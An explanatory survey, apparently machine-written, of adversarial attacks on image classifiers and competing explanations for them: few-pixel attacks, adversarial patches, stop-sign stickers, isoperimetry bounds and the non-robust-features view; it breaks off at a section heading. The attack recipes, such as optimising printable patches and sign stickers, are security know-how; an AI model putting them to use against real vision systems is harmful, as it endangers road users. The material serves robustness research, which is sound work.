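Random changes worked so often on the first two networks that many of those images must have been close to a decision boundary, where almost any change might alter the label. The mistakes also fit this explanation, since changing one pixel often changed the label from cat to dog but hardly ever to automobile. The choice of pixel and colour mattered far more on VGG16, so there is stronger evidence there that a few pixels were decisive.

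The changed pixel is often easy to spot, because its colour values moved by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255 on these networks. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) used a similar search with five pixels and penalised visible changes, which reduced the average to about 19 levels. An attacker can therefore make the change fainter by altering a few more pixels.

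### Larger pictures need more pixels

One pixel is 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 picture but only 0.002% of the 227 by 227 pictures that Su and colleagues took from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Changing one pixel fooled AlexNet on 16% of 150 of these pictures. This rate is lower than on CIFAR-10, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size. The search had 50 times as many positions to cover with no more queries, and AlexNet was a different and much less accurate network.

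*SparseFool* (2018) introduced an attack of the same name that can handle large images. It first runs DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, then treats the boundary around that point as flat. This lets it apply the rule for linear classifiers and change the pixels with the largest weights, one after another, until the image crosses the flat boundary. Like DeepFool, it repeats from the new image if the label hasn't changed. A setting called λ makes the attack aim slightly beyond the boundary, which speeds up the search but changes more pixels.

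*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that on ImageNet, SparseFool needed to change 0.21% of the pixels on average, about 105 in a 224 by 224 image, and took seven seconds per image. On digits, it changed about a third as many pixels as the saliency-map attack. A control that changed as many pixels as SparseFool typically did, but chose them at random, fooled the networks far less often, so SparseFool's success depends on which pixels it picks.

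SparseFool needs the network's weights. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sparse-RS* that random search can work very well for an attacker who sees only the network's scores. The attacker fixes the number of pixels to change, say 50, then picks that many at random and gives them random colours. At each step the attacker swaps some of those pixels for others, gives the new ones random colours, and keeps the swap only if it lowers the network's score for the correct class relative to the others. The attacker swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

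Croce and colleagues reported that this search beat every other few-pixel attack they compared, including those that use gradients. It also works on regions. It succeeded very often with a square of 20 by 20 pixels on a 224 by 224 image (0.8% of the area) and with a frame two pixels wide around the edge (3.5%). The frame leaves the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, untouched.

Random search is no longer always the strongest attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares it with sparse PGD, a version of PGD that updates both the pixel values and the choice of pixels. On an XCiT, a vision transformer that cuts the picture into small tiles and combines information from all of them, each attack could change 50 pixels per ImageNet picture. Random search left 40.3% of images correctly classified, and sparse PGD left 30.5%. The order reversed on networks trained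 against sparse attacks, where a gradient-based attack left 75 to 84% correctly classified and random search left only 35 to 61%. Testing those networks with only the gradient-based attack would have made them seem much more robust than they were, as also happened with defences against dense attacks.

The new attack in that work combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to choose candidate pixels but keeps a change only if the loss rises. In the measurements behind this design, the gradient was often a poor predictor of the effect of changing a new pixel, but it was more reliable for choosing which changed pixels to restore.

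| Attack | Pictures | Pixels changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | digits, 28 × 28 | 32 on average (4%) | 97.1% reach a chosen wrong label |
| One pixel | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 1 (0.1%) | 22.6 to 35.2% get any wrong label |
| One pixel | ImageNet, 227 × 227 | 1 (0.002%) | 16% get any wrong label |
| Random search | ImageNet, XCiT | 50 (about 0.1%) | 40.3% of images unbroken |
| Sparse PGD | ImageNet, XCiT | 50 (about 0.1%) | 30.5% of images unbroken |

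An attacker needs to change more pixels in a larger image, but not necessarily a larger share of them. For example, 32 pixels make up 4% of a digit image, while 50 pixels make up only 0.1% of an ImageNet photograph.

### Noise and squares on the pixels that matter most

The attacks so far search for the most damaging change. In *Inequality Phenomenon in $l_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method. They used an attribution map to find the pixels that seem to matter most, then damaged them without tuning the damage to the network.

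Their inductive noise attack starts by computing the map and choosing a threshold. A mask m has the value 1 at every pixel whose attribution exceeds the threshold and 0 everywhere else. The attacker then draws a random number δ for each pixel from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and uses it in one of two ways:

$$x' = x + m\odot\delta \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

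The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so pixels outside the mask keep their values. The left formula adds the noise to the masked pixels, and the right formula replaces those pixels with the noise. If a masked pixel has the value 0.80 and the noise is 0.15, adding gives 0.95 and replacing gives 0.15. Lowering the threshold brings more pixels into the mask and makes the attack stronger.

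Adding noise to a pixel leaves its original value partly in place, whereas substituting noise destroys it. Classifier B from the earlier example gets its whole margin of 0.5 from ten pixels. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to those pixels typically moves the score by less than 0.1, and the answer stays "cat". Replacing them with the same noise, centred on mid-grey, removes the margin and leaves the answer to chance. Replacing Classifier A's top ten pixels in the same way reduces its margin by only 0.0005 on average.

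The inductive occlusion attack covers regions instead of scattered pixels. The attacker ranks the pixels by attribution and paints a solid black, grey or white square centred on each of the highest-ranked ones. The attacker can begin with one small square, then add more squares or use larger ones until the label changes or the attack reaches a fixed limit.

An attack limited to a small number of squares can still change much of the image. Ten non-overlapping squares, each 41 pixels wide (20 pixels on either side of the centre pixel), cover about a third of a 224 by 224 photograph. A network that fails after losing that much was not necessarily relying on a small part of the picture.

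The colour of the square also matters. Grey comes closest to "no information" in most photographs, but on a picture of a white digit, a white square looks like extra ink and a black one may look like a hole or a shadow. It is therefore sensible to test all three colours. If the label changes only under white squares, the colour may have caused the change, rather than the loss of the pixels underneath.

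Both attacks need only a map, not a new optimisation for each image. An attacker without the target network's weights can compute the map on a substitute network and hope that the two networks depend on similar pixels. Duan and colleagues found that both attacks easily fool networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

### Patches that work on any picture

Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017. A patch is a small picture, often a colourful disc, that makes a network give a label of the attacker's choice when someone puts it anywhere in a scene. There is no limit on how the patch looks. Its creators found it by solving

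$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\Big[\log P\big(\text{target}\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

Here p is the patch, x is a photograph, l is a position in it, and t is a change of size and rotation. The function A applies t to the patch and pastes the result into x at l. P is the probability the network assigns to the target class.

The attacker draws a random photograph, position, size and angle, pastes in the current patch, and computes the gradient of the target class's probability with respect to the patch's pixels. The attacker then averages the gradient over a batch of such draws, adjusts the patch slightly, and repeats with a new batch.

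This procedure is why a single printed patch works on so many pictures. A detail that helps only next to a particular dog, or only when the patch is upright, raises the target's probability in few of the draws, so it has little influence on the result. The procedure instead produces a pattern that strongly raises the target's probability in almost any surroundings. Convolutional networks make this easier because they apply the same small filters across the whole image, so a pattern that triggers a filter in one corner will trigger it in another.

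In the best-known demonstration, by Brown and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed patch next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch worked better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. It contains more of the features that the network associates with toasters than a real toaster does.

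Making a patch usually requires the weights of some network, though not necessarily the target's. Brown and colleagues made patches that push many different images to a chosen label, and trained them on several networks at once so that they would transfer to others. Croce and colleagues later made patches of this kind with random search, without using any weights.

### Stickers on real objects

A digital attacker can set any pixel to any value, but a physical attacker controls only the object in front of the camera, and the distance, angle, light and printer all alter the result. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) reviewed 94 physical attacks in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* and say these difficulties are why most research stays digital. They still consider physical attacks the more realistic threat, because the attacker needs no access to the system's internal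 data. The attacks they cover include printed T-shirts, eyeglasses, make-up and projected light, and many target systems that locate people or recognise faces.

Kevin Eykholt and colleagues published the most famous test, on stop signs, in 2018. They first computed a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that pushed most changes to zero, to find where the network was most vulnerable. They then restricted the attack to a few rectangular stickers in those places and optimised their colours. To make the stickers work in real conditions, they optimised over photographs of the sign from various distances and angles, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

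A few black and white stickers that could pass for vandalism caused a network to classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. It made this error in every test photograph taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

These numbers are impressive, but they are weak evidence about cars on the road. Eykholt and colleagues had the weights of the network, a small one trained only to tell American road signs apart, and they gave it pictures cropped to the sign. A vehicle has to find the sign in the scene first. In 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues tried such signs on two standard detectors, programs that both locate and label objects, and the detectors still reported stop signs. This shows that a sticker that fools one system may not fool another, but it doesn't prove that detectors are safe, because attackers soon designed stickers for them as well.

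### Taking evidence away or adding false evidence

Most of these attacks remove evidence for the right class and add evidence for a wrong one at the same time, so they don't show that image classifiers depend on a few pixels.

The six-pixel attack lowered classifier B's score by 0.6. Half of that drop came from removing what the pixels contributed, and half from making them count for "dog". If the attacker had only turned the six pixels mid-grey, the score would have fallen by 0.3 and the answer would still have been "cat". So even though classifier B depends on only ten of 10,000 pixels, the attack had to add false evidence to change the answer.

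A patch can fool a classifier by adding false evidence, without hiding the object. In the printed-patch demonstration, the banana remained in full view. Suppose a network adds up evidence from 100 regions of a picture, and each gives "banana" 0.1 points, for a total of 10. Covering any one region lowers the banana score by only 0.1, so the network doesn't rely on any single region. But if nothing limits how much one region can contribute, a patch that gives "toaster" 12 points changes the network's answer to "toaster". This is a serious security flaw, even though the network used evidence from the whole picture.

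The digit experiments of Papernot and colleagues give some evidence that adding ink to a digit matters more than removing it. The digits are white on black, so brightening pixels adds ink and darkening them removes it. Brightening succeeded 97.1% of the time and darkening 64.7%, though the successful darkening attacks changed slightly fewer pixels. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest labels to reach by brightening, probably because they have few strokes and the attacker could only add more. When the brightening attack started from an empty black image, the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 looked like those digits to a person, so at least some of the added "noise" was a crude drawing of the target.

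This suggests that adding false evidence accounts for much of the attack's success. It doesn't separate the two effects completely, since erasing part of an 8 can also leave a 3.

A direct test of over-reliance should remove evidence and add as little as possible. Inductive noise and occlusion come closest, because neither steers the network towards a particular wrong class. They still need controls, such as making the same change at random pixels. Grey squares are unusual in photographs, so a network may fail on them wherever they are. If it fails just as often with squares in random places, the chosen pixels mattered no more than others.

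The random squares should fall on the object. Most of the area in many photographs is background, so a square placed at random will usually miss the object, and the comparison would then show only that the network relies on the object more than on the background. It also helps to change the pixels that the attribution map ranks lowest. If that does as much harm as changing the top-ranked pixels, the map is a poor guide for that network and the test has failed, whether or not the label changed.

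The other control is to check whether people can still name the object after the change. If they can't, the attack has destroyed most of the evidence for it. Papernot and colleagues ran this test online with 349 participants, who read 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They still read about 90% correctly with up to about 14% of the pixels turned white, but beyond that accuracy dropped to 71%. Since the average successful attack changed 4% of the pixels, most of the altered digits should have stayed readable. The test doesn't support Papernot and colleagues' further claim that people could not perceive the changes, because they asked participants only whether they saw a digit and which one it was.

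*SparseFool* notes that changes to a very small number of pixels are hard to notice, but become quite visible as the number grows. Visible changes can still test whether a classifier relies too much on a few input features, so sparse attacks should be judged by whether enough of the object remains for a person to name it.

| | Dense attack | Few-pixel attack | Patch or sticker | Inductive noise or occlusion |
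|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | most or all pixels, each by a small amount | from one pixel to a few per cent, by any amount | one or a few regions, by any amount | the pixels or regions with the highest attribution |
| Visibility | often invisible at the smallest budgets | specks, sometimes hard to spot | obvious, but may pass for decoration or graffiti | obvious |
| Access needed | weights, a substitute network or many queries | weights or many queries | weights, a substitute or many queries to make it; none to the camera's data to use it | an attribution map, from the target or a substitute |
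| What success reveals | oversensitivity, if the change is irrelevant to people | that a few pixels can change the answer, by removing evidence, adding false evidence or both | that a small region can outweigh the rest of the picture | over-reliance, if random changes do less harm and people still recognise the object |

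## The view that many tiny changes add up

One explanation of oversensitivity is that a dense attack changes thousands of pixels at once. Each change is too small to matter on its own, but they all push the classifier's score in the same direction, so their total effect can be large. A more abstract version of this view is that when images have this many pixels, almost every image lies close to one with a different label, however the classifier draws its boundaries.

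### A sum with many terms

A dense attack moves a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues write this as εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with n, although no pixel value changes by more than ε. With classifier A's weights of 0.002 and an ε of 8/255, an attack on 100 pixel values moves the score by 0.006. An attack on all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture would move it by 9.4.

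Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only ε times m times the square root of n, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. For 10,000 pixels that is 0.006, compared with 0.63 for the attack. This is why a network can classify an image correctly despite visible noise and still misclassify it after an invisible perturbation.

Engineers build deep networks largely from linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks as a whole are not linear. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a network of ReLUs is made up of linear pieces. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks are too linear to resist this kind of attack.

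Szegedy and colleagues had instead suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny, extremely rare pockets, scattered so densely that there is one near every image, much as there is a fraction near every number. To compare the two ideas, Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the direction of the gradient-sign attack. The class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and once the label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. This suggests that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than tiny pockets. It also helps explain why they transfer between networks, since a perturbation only has to point in roughly the right direction to fool a second network.

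Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether different models make the same mistakes. They attacked a deep network and gave the altered digits to a shallow linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which is strongly nonlinear and responds only to images close to a stored prototype, the figure was 54.3%. The gap suggests that the deep network behaves partly like a linear classifier. But 54.3% is still a lot of agreement for a supposedly very different model, and they concede that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

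The RBF network also made its mistakes with much less confidence than the linear classifier. Under the gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.25, it got 55.4% of digits wrong, with an average confidence of 1.2% on those mistakes. The linear classifier got 99.9% wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. However, RBF networks generalise poorly to new images, and attempts to train deep versions failed.

Averaging the predictions of twelve networks, each trained from a different random starting point, didn't help either. The group still got 91.1% of attacked digits wrong, so the weakness is not specific to individual networks.

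### Why most images lie near an edge

Of all the 100-by-100-pixel pictures in which every pixel is either black or white, about 95% have between 4,900 and 5,100 white pixels. If a classifier answers "light" when more than half the pixels are white and "dark" otherwise, flipping about 100 pixels, or 1% of the image, is enough to change its answer for nearly all of these pictures.

A more sophisticated classifier can't do much better because of a result from isoperimetry, the study of how small a shape's edge can be for its volume. In two dimensions, a circle has the shortest edge for its area, and most of that area is well away from the edge. In thousands of dimensions, even the shape with the smallest edge for its volume has almost all of its volume close to the edge.

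Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, turned this into a theorem about every possible digital image of n by n pixels. Each pixel has h values between 0 and 1 (one for grey, three for colour). Take any classifier at all, and any class that contains no more than half of these images. Then for every c > 0, less than a share

$$2e^{-2c^2}$$

of the images in that class keep their label under all perturbations of size up to

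$$\big(2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n\big)^{1/\max(p,1)}$$

Here p identifies the measure of size, with p = 0 for ℓ0 and p = 2 for ℓ2. For larger p, the squares and square root in the ℓ2 size become p-th powers and a p-th root, and the result approaches the ℓ∞ size as p grows.

The proof treats two images as neighbours if they differ in a single value. Suppose many images in a class were robust, meaning that every image within about n steps of them was also in the class. Isoperimetry implies that a set of images grows enormously when we add everything within n steps of it. Enlarging the set of robust images in this way would make it bigger than the class that must contain it, which is impossible.

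For grey images of 224 by 224 pixels, the bound with c = 1.63 implies that fewer than 1% of the images in the class are robust.

| Measure | Bound | Value for n = 224 | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (p = 0) | 2 + 1.63n | 367 pixels | 0.7% of the pixels, changed by any amount |
| ℓ2 (p = 2) | √(2 + 1.63n) | 19.2 | about 22 grey levels per pixel, if spread evenly |
| ℓ∞ (the limit as p grows) | 1 | 1 | the full range from black to white |

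The ℓ0 result concerns sparse changes. For ℓ2, Dai and Gifford have a second theorem that accounts for how finely an image records brightness. For 8-bit images of this size, it lowers the bound from 19.2 to about 5.0. A change of that size is small when spread over the whole image, since changing every pixel by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 7.0. But turning 25 pixels from black to white also gives an ℓ2 size of 5, and that change would be easy to see.

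The theorem gives no useful bound for ℓ∞. The exponent 1/p shrinks to zero, so the bound becomes 1 whatever the size of the picture, and a change of size 1 can turn any image into any other. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an invisible change to every pixel is enough to fool a classifier, although dense attacks do this.

Dai and Gifford prove that nobody can improve the bound much for classifiers in general. Their proof uses a classifier like the one above, which adds up the brightness of all the pixels and checks whether the total is more than half the maximum. The number of pixels an attacker must change to fool it also grows in proportion to n.

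### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the geometric idea on artificial data. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point was on. In 500 dimensions, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new points after training on 50 million.

They attacked this network with a version of PGD that could only move a point along its own sphere, so the correct label never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These errors were on the spheres themselves, which counts against some researchers' suggestion that adversarial examples exist only because attacks push images away from anything resembling the training data. In fewer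 than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far the errors of any classifier with a given error rate can be from other points in this data. In n dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly all of the sphere so lies in a thin band around its equator, wherever we put the poles. Errors are farthest from other points when they all lie in a cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the sphere reaches down to a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, above the equator, so it is still close to most points.

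If the error rate is 1%, the average distance to the nearest error can therefore be at most about 0.10. If the error rate is one in a million, the limit is about 0.21, so making 10,000 times fewer errors only about doubles the limit.

The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs and found distances close to this limit in all of them. A network can therefore resist attacks on the spheres only by making almost no errors.

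Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simple network whose units square their inputs, which suits the problem well. With an unlimited supply of training points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, it still made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect boundary requires, and attacks on it succeeded.

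*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another classifier that is nearly perfect on the spheres even under attack, so high dimension doesn't rule out a good method. The paper also explains why a more obvious method, copying the label of the nearest training point, usually gets the outer sphere wrong. In high dimensions, two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one. The nearest training point is therefore usually on the inner sphere.

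### Errors in random noise

Nic Ford and colleagues applied similar reasoning to photographs in 2019. They argued that adversarial examples and mistakes on noisy images are two signs of the same problem.

Suppose someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the network gets 1% of the noisy versions of an image wrong. If the decision boundary is flat, it must be 2.33σ away from the original image, because noise pushes the image at least that far in any given direction 1% of the time. The full noise vector is much longer, since it moves the image in every direction at once. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.1, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 39, while the boundary is only 0.23 away. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore reach the boundary with a change less than a hundredth as long as the noise.

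Real boundaries are not flat, but isoperimetry implies that at least half of the noisy images lie within 2.33σ of an error whatever the boundary's shape. Ford and colleagues measured how far images were from the boundary in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found distances close to those a flat boundary would give. They therefore recommended testing defences on random noise as well as on attacks.

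This is consistent with the earlier finding that training on random noise is a poor defence, because adversarial attacks can be much larger than the distance to the boundary that such training might achieve. On digits, the gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.25 has an ℓ2 size of 7. If the boundary is flat, a network that misclassifies only 1% of digits under noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 would have its boundary about 0.58 away. Noise training could achieve this and still leave the network vulnerable to an attack twelve times as long.

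The link with noise makes adversarial examples less mysterious, because we should expect them in any network that sometimes misclassifies noisy images. But it doesn't explain why networks misclassify noisy images that people can recognize.

### High-dimensional linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, think the linear argument overlooks that the score an attack has to overturn grows with the number of pixels, just as the attack's effect does. For Classifier A with n pixels, the margin is n × 0.002 × 0.025 and the attack moves the score by n × 0.002 × 0.0314, so the change in score is about 1.25 times the margin for any n.

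They checked this on handwritten 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels by about 50. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits required changes with an ℓ2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, these changes come to 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the larger images were hardly easier to attack.

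They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images have 10,000 pixels. The left half is always random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the whole right half equally. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, and then a person couldn't tell the class either. So a linear classifier need not be oversensitive, even on images with thousands of pixels.

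In the enlargement experiment, the new pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, so the evidence for the right answer grows as fast as the attack does. This needn't happen in a network. Engineers usually start training with random weights of size about 1/√n, where n is the number of pixels, so that the scores stay about the same size however many pixels there are. An attack that changes each pixel by ε can then move the score by about n × ε/√n, or ε√n, which grows with the number of pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for many standard designs at the start of training and found that the effect persisted afterwards. They also found that it was weaker with stronger regularisation, a training penalty that discourages steep responses.

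Separate evidence counts against the claim that networks are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that networks are less linear along the direction of an attack than along random directions. On the way from the original image to the attacked one, the gradient differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Adversarially trained networks were also more linear than standard ones, with up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same line, whereas we would expect them to be less linear if too much linearity caused the weakness.

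This is less damaging to the idea that small changes add up. The steepness of a function matters more to an attacker than its straightness, and a function can be almost perfectly straight but also almost flat, which leaves the attacker little to gain.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin have a different explanation, based on directions in which images hardly vary. Suppose a classifier can use two measurements, x and z. Cats have x close to 1 and dogs have x close to −1, while z is close to zero for both, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the classifier uses only x, its boundary is at a distance of 1 from a typical cat.

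Now let the score be x + 100z. On ordinary pictures, 100z is typically about 0.1, which is rarely enough to change the answer, so accuracy stays the same. But the boundary is now almost parallel to the data and only 0.01 from a typical cat, so an attacker can change the classifier's answer from cat to dog by lowering z by 0.01.

In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so photographs vary little in directions that look like fine speckle. This would explain why perturbations computed on deep networks look like noise. Perturbations for the linear classifiers of 3s and 7s, by contrast, are easy to see and look rather like an average 3 minus an average 7, so Tanay and Griffin doubt that these classifiers are good evidence about deep networks.

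In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) deliberately tilted the decision boundary of a four-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers. They changed its first-layer weights so that it responded strongly to 32 directions in which the data varied very little. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was still 92.0%, but the median ℓ2 size of the perturbations needed to fool it fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

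Both versions of the network take the same number of pixels and are equally accurate, so neither input size nor accuracy determines how easy a network is to fool. The researchers themselves tilted the boundaries, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training tilts them this way.

There is some evidence that classifiers learn to rely on low-variance directions in the training data. Tanay and Griffin found that linear classifiers trained with too little regularisation tilted along these directions as they overfitted to accidental features of the training images. Tanay and colleagues also planted invisible signals in as few as 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which was enough to make state-of-the-art networks vulnerable to those signals. So networks readily learn such directions when someone plants them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures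 that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

The high-dimensional view is compatible with most of this. A picture with more pixels has more directions in which images barely vary, so a classifier's boundary can tilt in more ways. Training would then determine how far an attacker can exploit that.

### Photographs are not random images

Dai and Gifford's theorem gives every possible image equal weight, and almost all possible images look like random static. When it shows that 99% of the images in the class "dog" are close to the boundary, nearly all of these are static that the classifier happens to label "dog". Photographs of dogs are such a tiny share of the class that all of them could be in the robust 1%. The theorem also applies to any consistent way of labelling images, including a person's, so it can't explain why a network changes its answer when a person doesn't.

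One reply is to prove a similar theorem for realistic images. Dai and Gifford describe earlier work by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues, who used isoperimetry to prove a limit on how robust any classifier can be on images from a generator, a program that turns random numbers into pictures. These images are much closer to photographs, but the limit depends on the generator, and nobody knows how well a given generator matches real photographs.

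Gilmer and colleagues asked whether the limit they had found on the spheres could hold for handwritten digits. They looked for a set that contained 1% of the digits but was as far as possible from the rest, and found one at an average distance of 6.59. A classifier that made all its errors in that set would be wrong on 1% of digits and still be very hard to attack. They also trained an ordinary network that was wrong on 0.7% of digits, and its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average, about a fifth of the distance that geometry alone would allow.

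Unlike points on the spheres, digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. Errors far out along a high-variance direction are far from most digits. When Gilmer and colleagues instead placed the errors along a low-variance direction, the average distance from a digit to a set of errors containing only 0.01% of the digits was just 0.084. Boundary tilting exploits the same weakness.

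Adversarial training also shows that robustness can be improved. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, a standard network gets almost every CIFAR-10 picture wrong, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues gets about half of them right. Both networks take inputs of 3,072 values, so high dimension can't account for the difference.

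## The view that classifiers use real but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks are easy to fool because they learn patterns that predict the class, even in new photographs, but that people don't notice and a tiny perturbation can reverse. Training only for accuracy rewards a classifier for using any predictive pattern, so a faint texture that predicts "cat" as well as ears and a tail do counts just as much.

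Suppose every picture of a cat carried a checkerboard pattern too faint for people to see, with each pixel 1/255 lighter or darker than it would otherwise be, and every picture of a dog carried the same pattern with light and dark swapped. A classifier could add up the pixels that are lightened in cat pictures and subtract the rest. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so this would cancel out most of the picture and leave the checkerboard, which would let the classifier tell cats from dogs very accurately. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 could then turn a cat's checkerboard into a dog's, and the classifier would label the picture "dog".

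Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because the answer "dog" is a mistake only in light of the different evidence people use. They also conclude that if a network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, attribution maps and similar tools can't explain its answers in a way that is both faithful to the network and meaningful to a person.

### Useful, robust and fragile patterns

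Ilyas and colleagues define a pattern (their word is "feature") as any function f that takes an image and returns a number, scaled so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a pattern is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho$$

This means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The pattern is robustly useful if it stays useful when an attacker picks the most harmful perturbation δ from the allowed set Δ, so that for some γ > 0

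$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, describes the left side of this formula as the pattern's correlation with the label under attack. A useful non-robust pattern, or fragile pattern for short, meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even for γ = 0, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class on average.

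The checkerboard scores almost 1 on the first formula and almost −1 on the second, given an attack budget of 2/255. A measure of how furry the animal looks might score 0.6 without an attack and 0.5 with one. In this framework, a classifier multiplies each pattern by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Standard training uses only the first score, so it favours the checkerboard. Adversarial training uses the second, which pushes the classifier to keep only patterns that remain useful under attack.

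The definitions of useful and non-robust patterns include some cases that don't fit the idea behind them. The score x + 100z from the boundary-tilting example counts as a useful non-robust pattern because it predicts the class and a tiny change in z can reverse it, even though z itself contains no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues credit Goh with this point and answer it with their experiments, in which a network has to learn from the fragile part alone. A network that had only z to learn from would learn nothing that helps it classify new pictures.

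### Taking the fragile patterns out of the training pictures

If fragile patterns cause the weakness, standard training on pictures without them should produce a network that is harder to fool. Nobody has a list of these patterns, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used design, on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attack that spread this budget evenly would change each pixel value by about two grey levels.

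The researchers then rebuilt every training image. To replace a picture of a frog, they took another training picture at random, say of a truck, and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it much as it had to the frog. They labelled the result "frog". The new picture contains the features the robust network uses to recognise a frog. The features it does not use are left over from the truck, and because the truck picture was chosen at random, they do not help predict the label.

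Finally they trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
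| Rebuilt with a standard network | standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The last row is a control that used a standard network as the filter. It gave almost no robustness, so rebuilding the images doesn't in itself protect a network. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps barely changed the 48% figure, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation.

The new network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. At the smaller budget, a network trained on rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 77% on its own training images, 62% on new rebuilt images and 48% on real ones. Part of the gap therefore comes from ordinary overfitting, and part from the difference between rebuilt and real images.

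Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ budgets and found that the robustness was more limited. Their network trained on rebuilt images kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They think the fragile patterns had come back. When they rebuilt the images again using the new network as the filter, the results mostly looked like their starting images, as they do when the filter is a standard network. If they are right, a network can still learn fragile versions of the robust patterns in its training images. The experiment then shows that the training images affect robustness, but not that the rebuilt images are free of fragile patterns.

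### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

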